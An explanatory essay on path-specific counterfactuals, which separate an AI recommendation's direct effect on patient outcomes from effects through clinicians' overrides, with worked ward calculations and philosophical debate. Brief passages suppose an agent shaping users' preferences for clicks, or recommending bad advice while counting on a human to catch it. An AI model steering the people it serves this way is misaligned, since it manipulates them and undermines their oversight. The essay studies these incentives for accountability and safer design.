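# Separating an AI's direct effects from effects that run through human responses

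## The problem and the causal terms it needs

Path-specific counterfactuals are calculations from causal inference, the study of what would happen, or would have happened, if something had been different. They calculate an action's effect on an outcome through some causal routes while holding the other routes as they would have been without the action. They were already used in health research and discrimination law when artificial intelligence researchers adopted them. An AI's action often affects an outcome partly through how people respond to it, and the outcome alone doesn't show how much came from the action directly and how much came from those responses.

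### A bad recommendation with a good outcome

Suppose a patient is in intensive care with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI system reads the patient's chart and recommends treatment C. The clinician in charge reads the same chart and can either accept the recommendation or override it with a treatment of her own. C is wrong for this patient but looks sensible, so she accepts it, and the patient dies.

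A reviewer now asks what would have happened if the AI had recommended treatment E instead. E is so much worse than C that the clinician would have noticed at once and overridden it with treatment D, and the patient would have lived. Recommending E would therefore have saved the patient, even though it was terrible advice. A reviewer who ranks recommendations by the outcomes they would have led to will put E above C. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a milder version of this case and gives the same warning that E can score well because the clinician responds with a different decision, whatever E's merits for the patient.

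Physicians react differently to worse advice, at least in simulation. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, sent 38 intensive care physicians on a mock ward round with a mannequin and a screen of dosing recommendations, and asked whether they would stop each recommended dose if a machine were about to administer it. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made the unsafe ones extreme under- or overdoses, so the 83% may well overstate how often physicians would catch a subtler mistake such as treatment C.

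Physicians can also adapt an AI's recommendation instead of accepting or overriding it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians a few difficult written cases, for which an expert panel had already graded every available treatment. Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions. If they had always followed the recommendation, the figure would have been 31.8%. They often chose a plan close to the recommended one, with somewhat different amounts of fluid or blood-pressure drugs, and were more likely to do so when the advice was poor than when it was good. Physicians without AI advice chose an optimal treatment in 47.1% of decisions. The difference from 56.3% was not statistically significant, so the experiment does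 not establish that the AI helped, but it does show that the quality of a decision can differ greatly from the quality of the advice.

E ranks above C by total effect, which is the change in the outcome when the action changes and everything downstream reacts as it would. A hospital deciding whether to install the system should use the total effect, because the system will work among that hospital's clinicians, with their habits. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; originally from 2001) illustrates this with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may change the course of the disease. The total effect, aspirin included, measures how much good the drug does under existing habits.

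A total effect measured in one setting may not hold in another. Pearl's example is a contraceptive pill that may cause thrombosis, a clotting disorder, but also prevents pregnancies, which themselves raise the risk of thrombosis. The pill's total effect depends on how likely the women taking it are to become pregnant, while its direct biological effect does not. Similarly, the total effect of recommending treatment E depends on how the clinician responds. On a ward where an exhausted clinician accepts whatever the AI recommends, recommending E kills the patient.

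### The model behind the story

To pull the two contributions apart, one needs a structural causal model: a set of variables, with an equation for each that fixes its value from its direct causes and its own random noise. Four variables are enough for the clinician's case. Let *S* be the patient's condition, *A* the AI's recommendation, *H* the clinician's decision and *Y* the outcome. Then

$$S = f_S(U_S), \quad A = f_A(S, U_A), \quad H = f_H(S, A, U_H), \quad Y = f_Y(S, A, H, U_Y).$$

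The *U* terms are noise terms, which stand for whatever affects the case but has no variable of its own, such as an undetected weakness in the patient's heart or how rushed the clinician was that morning. *H* can be "accept" or "override with D". The outcome depends on the patient's condition and the treatment given, which is the AI's if the clinician accepts and her own, D, if she overrides.

A causal graph draws the same structure, with an arrow into each variable from each of its direct causes. Two routes lead from the recommendation to the outcome. One is the arrow *A* → *Y*, along which the patient receives what the AI recommended. The other is *A* → *H* → *Y*, along which the recommendation changes what the clinician does. Her decision is therefore a mediator, a variable on a route from action to outcome. The graph contains less information than the equations because an arrow shows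 that the outcome depends on the treatment but not how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out that "direct" is always relative to the chosen variables. If we add the patient's blood pressure as a fifth variable, part of the direct route becomes a route through blood pressure.

An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves all the other equations alone. To intervene on the recommendation, we replace $f_A$ with *A* = E. The clinician still responds through $f_H$. This is different from comparing past patients for whom the AI recommended E with those for whom it recommended C. The AI based those recommendations on the patients' charts, so the patients in the E group may have been sicker to begin with, and the comparison would mix the effect of their sickness with the effect of the advice.

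A counterfactual is what a variable would have been in this same case if something had been set differently. "This same case" means that the noise stays as it was. The standard calculation, which Triantafyllou and colleagues also use, has three steps. The first is to infer from the record which noise values could have produced it. The second is to make the intervention, and the third is to run the equations again with the same noise. Here the record shows that a clinician accepted C and the patient died on it. This is evidence about her readiness to accept advice and his frailty, and what we infer about both carries over into the imagined case in which the AI recommends E. A record seldom determines the noise completely, so the answer is usually a probability.

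With *u* for the noise in this particular case, $Y_E(u)$ is the outcome had the AI recommended E, and the total effect of E is

$$Y_E(u) - Y_C(u).$$

C is the reference action, the one the other action is compared with. For a past case, the usual reference is what the AI actually did, so the second term is the actual outcome. But the effect depends on the reference chosen. If the clinician would have accepted a recommendation of D, for example, then recommending E makes no difference compared with recommending D, because the patient lives either way.

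The total effect sends the new recommendation down both routes at once. Separating the routes takes an outcome in which they carry different recommendations, for example

$$Y_{C,\,H_E}(u),$$

the outcome if the AI recommends C and the clinician acts as she would have acted on seeing E. This is a nested counterfactual, because one hypothetical question (what would she have done?) sits inside another (what would then have happened to the patient?). In the story she overrides with D and the patient lives. So a change in her response is enough to bring about the whole improvement, with the AI's recommendation still at C.

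In the reverse case, the AI recommends E and the clinician responds as she did to C. She accepted C, so she now accepts E, and the patient receives E and dies because she does not override it. When probabilities replace these certainties, the two mixed cases are used to define a mediated effect and a direct effect.

Nobody can observe a nested counterfactual in ordinary treatment, because the clinician sees only one recommendation and the patient's outcome follows from it. Pearl accepts that an experiment would generally have to test the same people under both conditions. He defends the idea as useful, giving the example of a firm that is considering hiding a decision from a competitor and reasonably wants to know the decision's effect without the competitor's reaction. Robins (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, prefers to avoid nested counterfactuals by splitting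 the treatment into separable components that a future randomized trial could set independently. For the clinician, this might mean a screen that shows E while the infusion pump holds C. No hospital should try that on a patient, but it could be tested on a mannequin in a simulation suite.

### Judging a past case and training an agent

One reason to separate these effects is accountability after the fact. When a patient has died, a reviewer may want to know what the AI's recommendation contributed and what the clinician's response contributed. Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated sepsis treatments and, for those that failed, looked for alternative actions that would very probably have prevented the failure. They scored effects on a scale where 1 means certain rescue. Even with a clinician who trusted the AI fairly well, close to 40% of the AI's alternative actions of this kind also had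 an effect above 0.75 through the clinician's responses alone, which a reviewer could not have seen from the total effects.

The same question arises about the clinician's own choices. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) consider a simulated patient whose treatment failed. They estimate that the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at one step and given vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, instead of mechanical ventilation. About 46% of that effect runs through the later actions of the clinician and the AI, and about 54% through the change in the patient's state. These percentages come from a simulator and depend on an assumption about how noise enters the equations, so they illustrate the method and are not findings about hospitals.

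The other purpose is to shape what an agent pursues. A system that recommends articles can earn more clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose rewarding such a system only for effects that do not pass through the users' preferences. The designer is not explaining a past case but comparing each candidate action with a default action, repeatedly, during training. Mistakes are therefore more serious than in the hospital's review, where a reviewer who is wrong about the clinician's likely response misjudges one death. If the designer is wrong about the users' likely response, training pushes the agent towards whatever the faulty calculation rewards.

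Success also means something different for each purpose. The reviewer wants a true account of one outcome, while the designer wants an agent with no reason to try to change people's preferences. Such an agent might still change them by accident.

In either case, it may not be possible to separate the effects. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that several causal models can match everything anyone observes and still imply different counterfactuals. On the ward, for example, years of records might show how often the clinician overrides recommendations like E, but not whether she would have overridden E on this particular morning, with this patient, given that she had been willing to accept C. Answering that question requires an assumption that the records can't supply.

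Separating an AI's direct effects from those that run through human responses depends on prior judgments. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that in real settings it is unclear how to divide the world into variables, that the designer has to select a default action, and that deciding which parts of the world an agent should have no incentive to influence is a complicated ethical choice.

Deciding which effects to credit to an AI is still partly an ethical question in medical cases where everyone wants the patient to live. Seven of the physicians in the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues wrote that the AI's advice had made them think harder about the case or reassess it, and one compared it to having somebody look over their work. If the tool does good by prompting this kind of reflection, a calculation that excludes the physicians' responses also excludes that benefit. Someone has to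 decide whether to credit the benefit to the AI before doing the calculation.

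## Calculating direct and mediated effects in a one-step case

The sepsis patient example did not involve chance. This example uses invented probabilities for many patients on a ward who have the same recorded condition. The clinician overrides 20% of recommendations of C and 70% of recommendations of E, and gives D instead. The survival rate is 50% for patients who receive C, 40% for those who receive E, and 80% for those who receive D.

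We also assume that her decision to override does not depend on anything unmeasured about the patient. If she tended to override when a patient looked stronger than the chart suggested, the 80% would partly reflect those patients' strength, and it would not apply to the patients whose treatment she did not change.

Survival after a recommendation of C is then

$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.56,$$

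and survival after a recommendation of E is

$$0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.68.$$

The total effect of recommending E instead of C is +0.12, or twelve more survivors in every hundred patients.

### Four effects and the questions they answer

Robins and Greenland (1992) showed in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* that, without special assumptions, randomizing an exposure does not separate its direct effects from those relayed through an intermediate variable. This is true even in a crossover trial, where each person goes through both conditions in turn. Pearl later defined the effects for structural causal models of any form and extended them to any chosen set of paths. In the formulas below, *Y* = 1 means the patient survives, and the subscripts work as before.

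The controlled direct effect is the change in survival when the recommendation changes and someone fixes the clinician's decision at a set value *h*:

$$\text{CDE}(h) = P(Y_{E,h}=1) - P(Y_{C,h}=1).$$

If the hospital takes away her power to override, this effect is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.10. If she always overrides, it is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, because the AI's treatment never reaches the patient. The −0.10 is the relevant figure for a hospital considering letting the AI act alone. Neither figure applies directly if clinicians stay in charge, because they sometimes accept the AI's treatment and sometimes override it.

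The direct effect, which Pearl calls the natural direct effect, leaves her decision where it would have been under C:

$$P(Y_{E,H_C}=1) - P(Y_C=1).$$

The patient gets E if she accepts, but she overrides only 20% of the time, as she does with C. Survival is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the direct effect is 0.48 − 0.56 = −0.08. Averaging the two controlled effects, weighted by how often she accepts and overrides C, gives the same result, 0.8 × (−0.10) + 0.2 × 0 = −0.08. The direct effect is how much harm E would do if it made her no more suspicious than C does.

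A treatment's natural direct effect can be zero even when its controlled direct effect is not. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only if he is on a certain drug, and whom the drug helps only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is calculated with his aspirin held at the amount he takes without the drug. That amount is none, so the drug does nothing for him and the effect is zero. The controlled direct effect is not zero if he gets the same dose of aspirin with and without the drug, because the drug then works.

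The mediated effect, which Pearl calls the natural indirect effect, keeps the recommendation at C and changes only her response:

$$P(Y_{C,H_E}=1) - P(Y_C=1).$$

She now overrides 70% of the time, but patients get C when she does not override. Survival is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.71, and the mediated effect is +0.15. A hospital could use this number to decide whether to train its clinicians to question C as often as they now question E. Triantafyllou and colleagues also use this version in their one-step sepsis case. The mediated effect has no controlled version because, although fixing the clinician's decision blocks the route through her, no variable in the model can be fixed to block the direct arrow from the recommendation to the outcome.

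A path-specific effect generalizes the direct and mediated effects. The analyst chooses a set *g* of arrows in the causal graph. In each variable's equation, the inputs that arrive along arrows in *g* respond to the new recommendation E, while all other inputs keep the values they would have had under C. If $Y^{g}_{E}$ is the outcome of running these altered equations, the path-specific effect is

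$$P(Y^{g}_{E}=1) - P(Y_C=1).$$

This quantity is the direct effect when *g* contains only the arrow *A* → *Y*, the mediated effect when *g* contains *A* → *H* and *H* → *Y*, and the total effect when *g* contains all three arrows.

The general definition becomes useful when there are more than two routes. Suppose a nurse also sees the recommendation. If it alarms her, she warns the clinician and also watches the patient more closely. Call her reaction *N*. To isolate the effect of her warning, the clinician has to hear the nurse's reaction to E while reading C on her own screen, and the nurse has to watch the patient as she would have under C:

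$$P(Y_{C,\,N_C,\,H_{C,N_E}}=1) - P(Y_C=1).$$

The nurse's reaction takes two values in one calculation, $N_E$ for the warning and $N_C$ for the watching, so no single instruction to the nurse could produce this outcome. That is why Pearl describes the method as deactivating paths instead of fixing variables. He also points out that an effect of this kind can be impossible to calculate from data even when all the noise terms are independent.

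On the ward, a positive total effect conceals a negative direct effect, and real data can show the same pattern. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2021) compares the share of confirmed COVID-19 cases that ended in death in China and in Italy, treating the country as the action and the patient's age as the mediator. In early March 2020, Italy's rate was 2.2 percentage points higher overall but lower in every age group, because its confirmed cases were much older. The mediated effect of changing the country from China to Italy was more than +3 points, and the direct effect was negative. In mid-March, around the time of reports that hospitals in northern Italy were close to collapse, the direct effect turned positive, while the mediated effect hardly changed. The two effects had opposite signs in 64 of 132 ordered pairs of countries (counting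 a cruise ship as a country). These figures depend on whom each country tested, so they are poor evidence about how well any country treated its patients, but they do show that opposite signs are common enough to expect.

### Where the missing 0.05 goes

The direct effect of −0.08 and the mediated effect of +0.15 sum to +0.07, which is 0.05 less than the total effect of +0.12. The sum falls short because an override helps more when it replaces a worse treatment. Overriding C raises a patient's chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.8, a gain of 0.3, while overriding E raises it from 0.4 to 0.8, a gain of 0.4. The mediated effect is calculated with the recommendation held at C, so each additional override counts as a gain of 0.3. When the AI recommends E, the additional overrides replace E, and each one adds 0.4. The switch from C to E increases the share of cases she overrides by 0.5, so the sum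 omits 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

Statisticians call this interaction: the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives a formula for this part of the total effect, the mediated interaction, which in the ward's terms is

$$P(Y_E=1) - P(Y_{C,H_E}=1) - P(Y_{E,H_C}=1) + P(Y_C=1),$$

or 0.68 − 0.71 − 0.48 + 0.56 = 0.05. The gap would vanish if an override were worth the same in both cases. Suppose that recommending E caused a delay, so that only 70% of patients survived when she overrode it. An override would then be worth 0.3 whichever treatment it replaced, and the direct and mediated effects would add up to the total exactly. In linear models, Pearl notes, they always do.

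An effect can also come entirely from interaction. In an example that von Kügelgen and colleagues repeat from a book by Pearl and Mackenzie, a drug activates a protein, and the two then attack a disease together. The patient recovers, but the drug's direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without the activated protein, and its mediated effect is zero because the activated protein does nothing without the drug.

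If we assume that anyone who would survive a worse treatment would also survive a better one, and that the clinician would override E whenever she would override C, we can identify the patients who make up the 0.05. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 would survive on either C or D but die on E. For 50 of these, the clinician would accept C but override E. These 50 survive whichever treatment the AI recommends, because they get C if it recommends C and D if it recommends E. The direct effect still counts them all as deaths, because it supposes that the clinician accepts E whenever she would have accepted C. The mediated effect counts none of them as rescues, because C would not have killed them.

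### Two exact splits

To divide the +0.12 without a remainder, one changes the recommendation along one route, then along the other, and measures the second change from where the first one ended. The four survival rates needed are already calculated:

| Treatment given if the clinician accepts | She responds as she would to C | She responds as she would to E |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| E | 0.48 | 0.68 |

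Changing the treatment first takes survival from 0.56 to 0.48 and then to 0.68, which gives a direct effect of −0.08 and a mediated effect of +0.20. Changing the clinician's response first takes survival from 0.56 to 0.71 and then to 0.68, which gives a mediated effect of +0.15 and a direct effect of −0.03. Both pairs sum to the total effect of +0.12. The mediated effect includes the 0.05 interaction when the treatment changes first, and the direct effect includes it when the response changes first.

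*Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) uses "pure direct effect" for the figure with the mediator at its reference value, here −0.08, and "total direct effect" for the figure with the mediator at its new value, here −0.03. Neither is the total effect. Without interaction, the two figures would be equal.

Recent medical papers use both splits. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, study whether racial differences in the accuracy of blood-oxygen readings affect who receives ventilation. Applied to the ward, their formulas give a direct effect of −0.08 and an indirect effect of +0.20. Dolmatov, Moodie and colleagues (2026), in *Semi- and non-parametric approaches to individualized treatment regimes*, develop rules for choosing each patient's treatment. Their formulas would give a direct effect of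 −0.03 and an indirect effect of +0.15. Someone who saw an AI's direct effect reported as −0.03 in one report and −0.08 in another might wrongly conclude that the AIs or the wards differed, when the reports had only defined the direct effect differently.

The number of versions of an effect grows with the number of routes. With two mediators, *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* distinguishes eight versions of the effect through one mediator alone, depending on the values at which the other routes are held. The versions with every other route held at the reference value do not generally sum to the total effect, for the same reason that −0.08 and +0.15 don't.

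### Choosing between them

A reviewer who wants to judge the AI's advice has good reason to prefer the treatment-first split. Suppose E were so obviously bad that the clinician always overrode it. Under the response-first split, its direct effect would then be zero, however lethal it was, because nobody would receive it. The direct effect would still be −0.08 under the treatment-first split, and more negative if E were deadlier. Bad advice should count against the AI even if someone always catches it. The treatment-first split also credits the clinician with all the harm her extra vigilance prevents.

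The objection to the treatment-first figures is that they attribute to the AI some deaths that would not have happened. Under the two assumptions about patients and clinicians made above, switching from C to E saves 150 patients in every 1,000 and kills 30. The 150 are those who would survive only on D, and whose clinician would accept C but override E. The 30 would survive on C but not on E, and their clinician would accept both. These numbers match the response-first figures, +0.15 and −0.03. The treatment-first figures also count the 50 patients who live either way, once as deaths caused by E and once as rescues by the clinician. A reviewer who wants to know which patients' outcomes the switch changed should leave those 50 out.

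The order of events on the ward gives no reason to calculate the effects by way of 0.48 rather than 0.71. Although the AI recommends E before the clinician responds, the effect compares two complete histories, one in which the AI recommends C and one in which it recommends E. The patient does not face treatment E with a clinician who is reacting to C in either history, so the 0.48 is as hypothetical as the 0.71.

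*Direct, indirect, and interaction effects based on principal stratification* (Lee, 2024) gives a more technical argument for the response-first split. Lee sorts cases by what the mediator would do under each treatment. He argues that the treatment and the mediator can interact only where both are present, which on the ward means where the AI recommends E and the clinician overrides it. Clinicians override 70% of the AI's recommendations of E, so the interaction is 0.7 × 0.1 = +0.07. Lee would report three parts: −0.10 for the direct effect with no override, +0.15 for the mediated effect and +0.07 for the interaction. If there must be only two parts, the response-first split is better on this view because it puts the whole +0.07 in the direct part (−0.10 + 0.07 = −0.03), while the treatment-first split puts 0.02 of it in the direct part and 0.05 in the mediated part.

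Lee acknowledges that the preference reverses when the treatment and the control are swapped. If E is the reference action and C the alternative, his argument favours +0.08 direct and −0.20 mediated for the move from E to C, which is the treatment-first split with the signs reversed. This may not matter much in a drug trial, because taking no drug is a natural starting point, but C and E are both recommendations, and neither is the absence of the other.

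Lee's three parts also depend on which response we code as zero, meaning that the mediator is absent. If we code overriding the AI's treatment as zero and accepting it as the active response, the same formulas give 0 for the direct effect, +0.15 for the mediated effect and −0.03 for the interaction. The direct effect changes from −0.10 to 0 even though the ward hasn't changed.

*A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect* (VanderWeele, 2013) avoids this problem by separating out the interaction. On the ward, the direct effect is −0.08, the mediated effect is +0.15 and the mediated interaction is +0.05, whichever response we call active. This seems the most candid way to report the result because it doesn't assign the 0.05 to either the AI or the clinician, but it won't satisfy a hospital committee that has to divide responsibility between them.

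Such a committee might average the two exact splits:

| Way of dividing the effect | Direct | Mediated | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl's direct and mediated effects | −0.08 | +0.15 | +0.07 |
| Treatment first | −0.08 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Response first | −0.03 | +0.15 | +0.12 |
| Average of the two orders | −0.055 | +0.175 | +0.12 |

The average is the Shapley value for two contributors, which here are the two routes. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among any number of contributors, including several agents. Each contributor's share is what it adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the contributors could join. The average favours neither order. It also has an advantage over both exact splits, whose shares change size depending on which action we start from, as Lee's case showed. If we make E the reference action and work out the move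 to C, the average gives shares of +0.055 and −0.175, the same sizes as before with opposite signs.

But the average doesn't correspond to any change a hospital could imagine making. The −0.08 is the harm from E when the clinician is only as alert as she is with C, and the −0.03 is the harm when she is already alert. Of the 50 patients who live either way, a committee that adopts the average of −0.055 blames the AI for endangering 25 and credits the clinician with rescuing 25. Splitting a disputed sum in half may be fair when neither side has the better claim, but someone who holds an AI answerable for dangerous advice that others catch will dispute that this is such a case, and will think the AI should be blamed for endangering all 50.

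More data would not help the committee choose between the two splits. Better records could correct the override rates or the survival rates, and therefore every number in the table, but people who agreed on all of those rates could still disagree about the 0.05. Reporting the mediated effect as a percentage of the total would not help either. It is 125% of the total in the response-first split and 167% in the treatment-first split, and both figures exceed 100% because the direct effect is negative in both splits.

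Many decisions don't require splitting the total effect into direct and mediated parts. If the AI will keep recommending C and the hospital wants to know what more sceptical clinicians would achieve, it should compare 0.71 with 0.56. If the AI already recommends E and the hospital wants to know what it would lose if clinicians came to trust E as much as they trust C, it should compare 0.48 with 0.68. If the hospital can replace E with C and keep clinicians as alert as E has made them, it should compare 0.71 with 0.68. Each question has one answer on this ward, and the answers conflict only when someone wants two of them to add up to the total effect.

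## Drawing the graph: where the AI's act ends and the human response begins

All the calculations for the ward used one graph, in which the AI's act is a single recommendation and the human response is a single clinician's decision to accept or override it. An analyst who defines either one differently is asking a different question and may get a different answer for the same ward.

### What counts as the AI's act

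The narrowest definition of the AI's act is a single output, such as the recommendation of E for one patient. This definition suits a reviewer investigating one death. It treats the clinician's training and her opinion of the system as background, because both came before the recommendation.

The AI's act can also be defined more broadly, as its policy. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) defines a policy as a function that takes whatever the agent observes before deciding, plus some random noise, and returns a decision. A new policy changes the recommendations for many patients. If it often recommends E and clinicians see how those patients fare, they may start overriding E more or less than 70% of the time. What they learn is an effect of the policy, although it was only background when the act was a single output.

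The broadest choice is deployment, where the comparison is with a ward that has no AI. Sivaraman and colleagues made this kind of comparison between physicians with and without AI advice. Deployment can also have effects that don't come from any recommendation. If a hospital cuts a night shift because it now has the AI, a patient may die for lack of staff on a night when every recommendation was correct. Reviewing the deployment would connect the AI to the death, which reviewing the outputs would not, but the connection runs through the hospital's managers, and they should answer for it.

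### What counts as the human response

The clinician forms a belief about the recommendation, makes a decision and then acts. Any of these could be the mediator, and the effects depend on which one the analyst picks.

Suppose the software requires an extra confirmation before it releases E, and on busy shifts the clinician sometimes switches to D just to avoid it. Suppose also that, of the 50 percentage points by which E raises her override rate, 30 come from her doubts about E and 20 from the confirmation step. With her decision as the mediator, the direct effect is still −0.08. With her belief as the mediator, the direct effect depends on what happens if the AI recommends E but she believes what she would have believed about C. She then overrides 40% of the time, and survival is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56, the same as under C, so the direct effect is zero. The confirmation step's effect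 now counts as direct because it doesn't work by changing her belief, and it saves exactly as many patients as E would otherwise have lost. The mediated effect falls from +0.15 to +0.09.

Both versions are valid. The belief suits someone who worries that an AI deceives or persuades people, and the decision suits someone who wants to know who controlled the treatment. The decision is easier to measure because the hospital's software records it, while researchers have to infer a belief or ask about it.

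Using the clinician's decision as the mediator also has a drawback. Suppose she decides on D but enters the wrong dose into the infusion pump because the screen still shows the dose for E. The error then counts towards the AI's direct effect, even though she made it. If the mediator is instead what she physically does, the error counts as part of the human response.

The response can also belong to a whole population. Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026), in *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*, study online platforms where people and AI-driven accounts interact and nobody knows for certain which accounts are which. They want to know how the average outcome for the humans would differ if the platform applied some treatment to every account instead of to none, including whatever spreads from one account to another. In their equations, a user's outcome depends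 on her own treatment, on other users' treatments and on other users' outcomes in the previous round. What they call a direct effect is the effect of her own treatment. It therefore includes her own reaction to what she sees, which on the ward was the very thing that made an effect mediated. (They tested the method on a simulated platform where language models played both the humans and the bots, so the test is of the method and not of how people behave.)

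### How an arrow can disappear

The word "direct" also changes its meaning when the act and the response stay the same. Add one node to the ward's graph, *T*, for the treatment the patient receives. The recommendation and the clinician's decision together determine *T*, and the outcome depends on *T* and the patient's condition:

$$T = f_T(A, H), \quad Y = f_Y(S, T, U_Y).$$

The graph no longer has the arrow *A* → *Y*. Pearl describes a direct effect as an influence that no other variable in the model mediates, and in that sense the recommendation no longer has one, although nothing on the ward has changed, including which patients live and die.

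The −0.08 is also unchanged, but it is now the effect along *A* → *T* → *Y*, and the +0.15 is the effect along *A* → *H* → *T* → *Y*. Describing the −0.08 as "the effect that does not pass through the clinician's decision" is correct for both graphs, but readers can interpret "the direct effect" correctly only if they know which graph the analyst drew.

In *Path-Specific Effects*, the philosopher Weinberger draws the contraceptive example with an arrow straight from the pill to thrombosis. The arrow stands for a blood chemical that the pill produces, along with anything else the analyst has left out. An analyst can calculate the effect that runs through pregnancy without knowing about the chemical. But Weinberger requires that nothing left out of the direct route influence the mediator in the graph. The nurse from the earlier example violates this requirement because she both watches the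 patient and warns the clinician. If the analyst leaves her out, she becomes a hidden common cause of the clinician's decision and the patient's survival, and some of the benefit of her watching may look like a benefit of the override.

The total effect, by contrast, is +0.12 however many nodes the analyst draws between the recommendation and the outcome. Hitchcock (2001), in *A Tale of Two Effects*, argues that talk of causes conflates two concepts, net effects and component effects. As Weinberger explains it, a contraceptive pill may prevent thrombosis on balance (its net effect) while promoting it through a blood chemical (a component effect), and people hesitate to say whether the pill prevents thrombosis because they haven't settled which effect they mean.

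Weinberger objects that Hitchcock doesn't explain how the two concepts relate. Weinberger proposes that a path's effect is the effect a particular change would have through that path if the other paths did not transmit the change. This explains why the −0.08 stayed the same when the graph was redrawn, because "change the recommendation, but let the clinician act as she would have acted on C" is the same instruction in both graphs.

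### How much detail to draw

Because adding a node can remove an arrow, a rule for when to stop adding nodes would be useful, but philosophers have not found a general one. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) discusses a road accident that an engineer blames on the road's design, a sociologist on a nearby pub and a psychologist on the driver's recent breakup. Each answer is reasonable, and a suitable choice of variables will produce any of them. According to the paper, this choice is partly subjective, but modellers must be able to justify it.

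Interventionism defines causes by what would change under an intervention. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that this theory can't justify a choice of variables, because it places no effective limits on which ones we may use. On the ward, it gives no reason to choose the clinician's decision over something finer, like her eye movements, or broader, like "the care team's response". The reason has to come from what somebody could do with the answer. A hospital can train clinicians to override more often, so the graph should include their decisions. It should also include their eye movements if the hospital is redesigning the screen.

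Some philosophers find this relativity troubling. James Woodward, who developed the interventionist theory, originally defined causes relative to a set of variables but later removed that condition from his most general definition. Parkkinen recounts this change in *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) and thinks Woodward should have kept the condition. According to Kevin McCain, Michael Strevens objects that the relative definition makes it a matter of perspective whether one thing contributes to another at all. In *How to Trace a Causal Process*, Gallow offers a rival theory whose claims about causation still hold when any further variable is added.

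Someone assessing an AI can mostly stay out of this dispute, because the recommendation is a cause of the patient's survival in both of the ward's graphs. Only its directness differs, which does no harm as long as the report names the route. But a single arrow can hide routes with opposite effects. *Routes, Processes, and Chance Lowering Causes* (2004) opens with an example in which moderate drinking lowers the risk of heart disease by raising "good" cholesterol and increases it by raising homocysteine. One arrow from drinking to heart disease is accurate, but nobody can use it to ask what drinking would do if it didn't raise homocysteine.

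### Anticipation, prediction and repeated exchange

So far the AI has acted first and the human has responded, but people sometimes respond to what they know of an AI's policy before it has produced any output. Suppose the hospital replaces a system that always recommends C for this condition with one that recommends E for one patient in ten, and tells the clinician about the change. She becomes warier of all the system's recommendations and overrides C 40% of the time instead of 20%. For a patient to whom both systems would recommend C, the chance of survival rises from 0.56 to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62. Comparing the two systems' outputs would show no effect on him, even though the change of policy raised his chance of survival by 0.06.

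The analyst can represent this without an arrow that runs backwards in time by adding a node for the policy and another for what the clinician knows about it, with arrows from the policy to her knowledge and from her knowledge to her decision. Pearl's example of a firm that hides a decision from a competitor has this structure, and he notes that the firm might instead bluff the competitor into reacting to a decision it never took. A hospital could likewise change the policy without telling anyone, or announce a change and not make it. The knowledge node also helps the analyst avoid attributing the clinician's wariness to the policy when it comes from a false rumour she would have heard under either system.

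Even when an AI chooses its recommendation by predicting the clinician's response, the graph has no arrow from her response to the recommendation. Suppose the AI has learned that this clinician nearly always overrides E with D, and recommends E for that reason. The AI can't observe a decision she hasn't made yet, so it relies on her record, which is evidence of how she will decide. Carey and colleagues give the example of a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Whether students will fall ill matters to her decision, but she can't respond to it because she can't know it in advance. In the clinician's case, the part of her record that the AI relies on therefore gets its own node, with an arrow to the recommendation. Her habits of mind shaped that record and also shape her present decision. If the analyst leaves all this out, recommendations and overrides will be correlated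 in the hospital's data partly because the AI tailors its advice to the clinician, and the advice will seem to influence her more than it does.

Even with the right graph, we can't tell from the effect of one recommendation why the AI made it. Intervening on the recommendation replaces the AI's own equation, so for the same patient and clinician, the effect is the same whether the AI recommended E out of ignorance or because it was counting on the clinician to override it. To tell these apart, one could compare the AI's policy with a policy that has no access to the clinician's record, or look at the AI's incentives. Carey and colleagues distinguish variables that an optimal policy has to respond to from variables that an agent can control through its decision to improve its score. If the AI's score is the patient's survival, the clinician's record may be in the first group and her decision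 in the second. The graph shows only that such incentives are possible, and whether they exist depends on the equations.

In a repeated exchange, each side's act is also a response. For example, the AI recommends a treatment, the clinician overrides it, the patient's condition changes and the AI recommends something else. An arrow from the AI to the clinician and another back would form a loop, and the definitions used so far require a graph without loops. Unrolling the graph in time avoids the loop by using a separate node for each recommendation, each decision and the patient's condition at each step.

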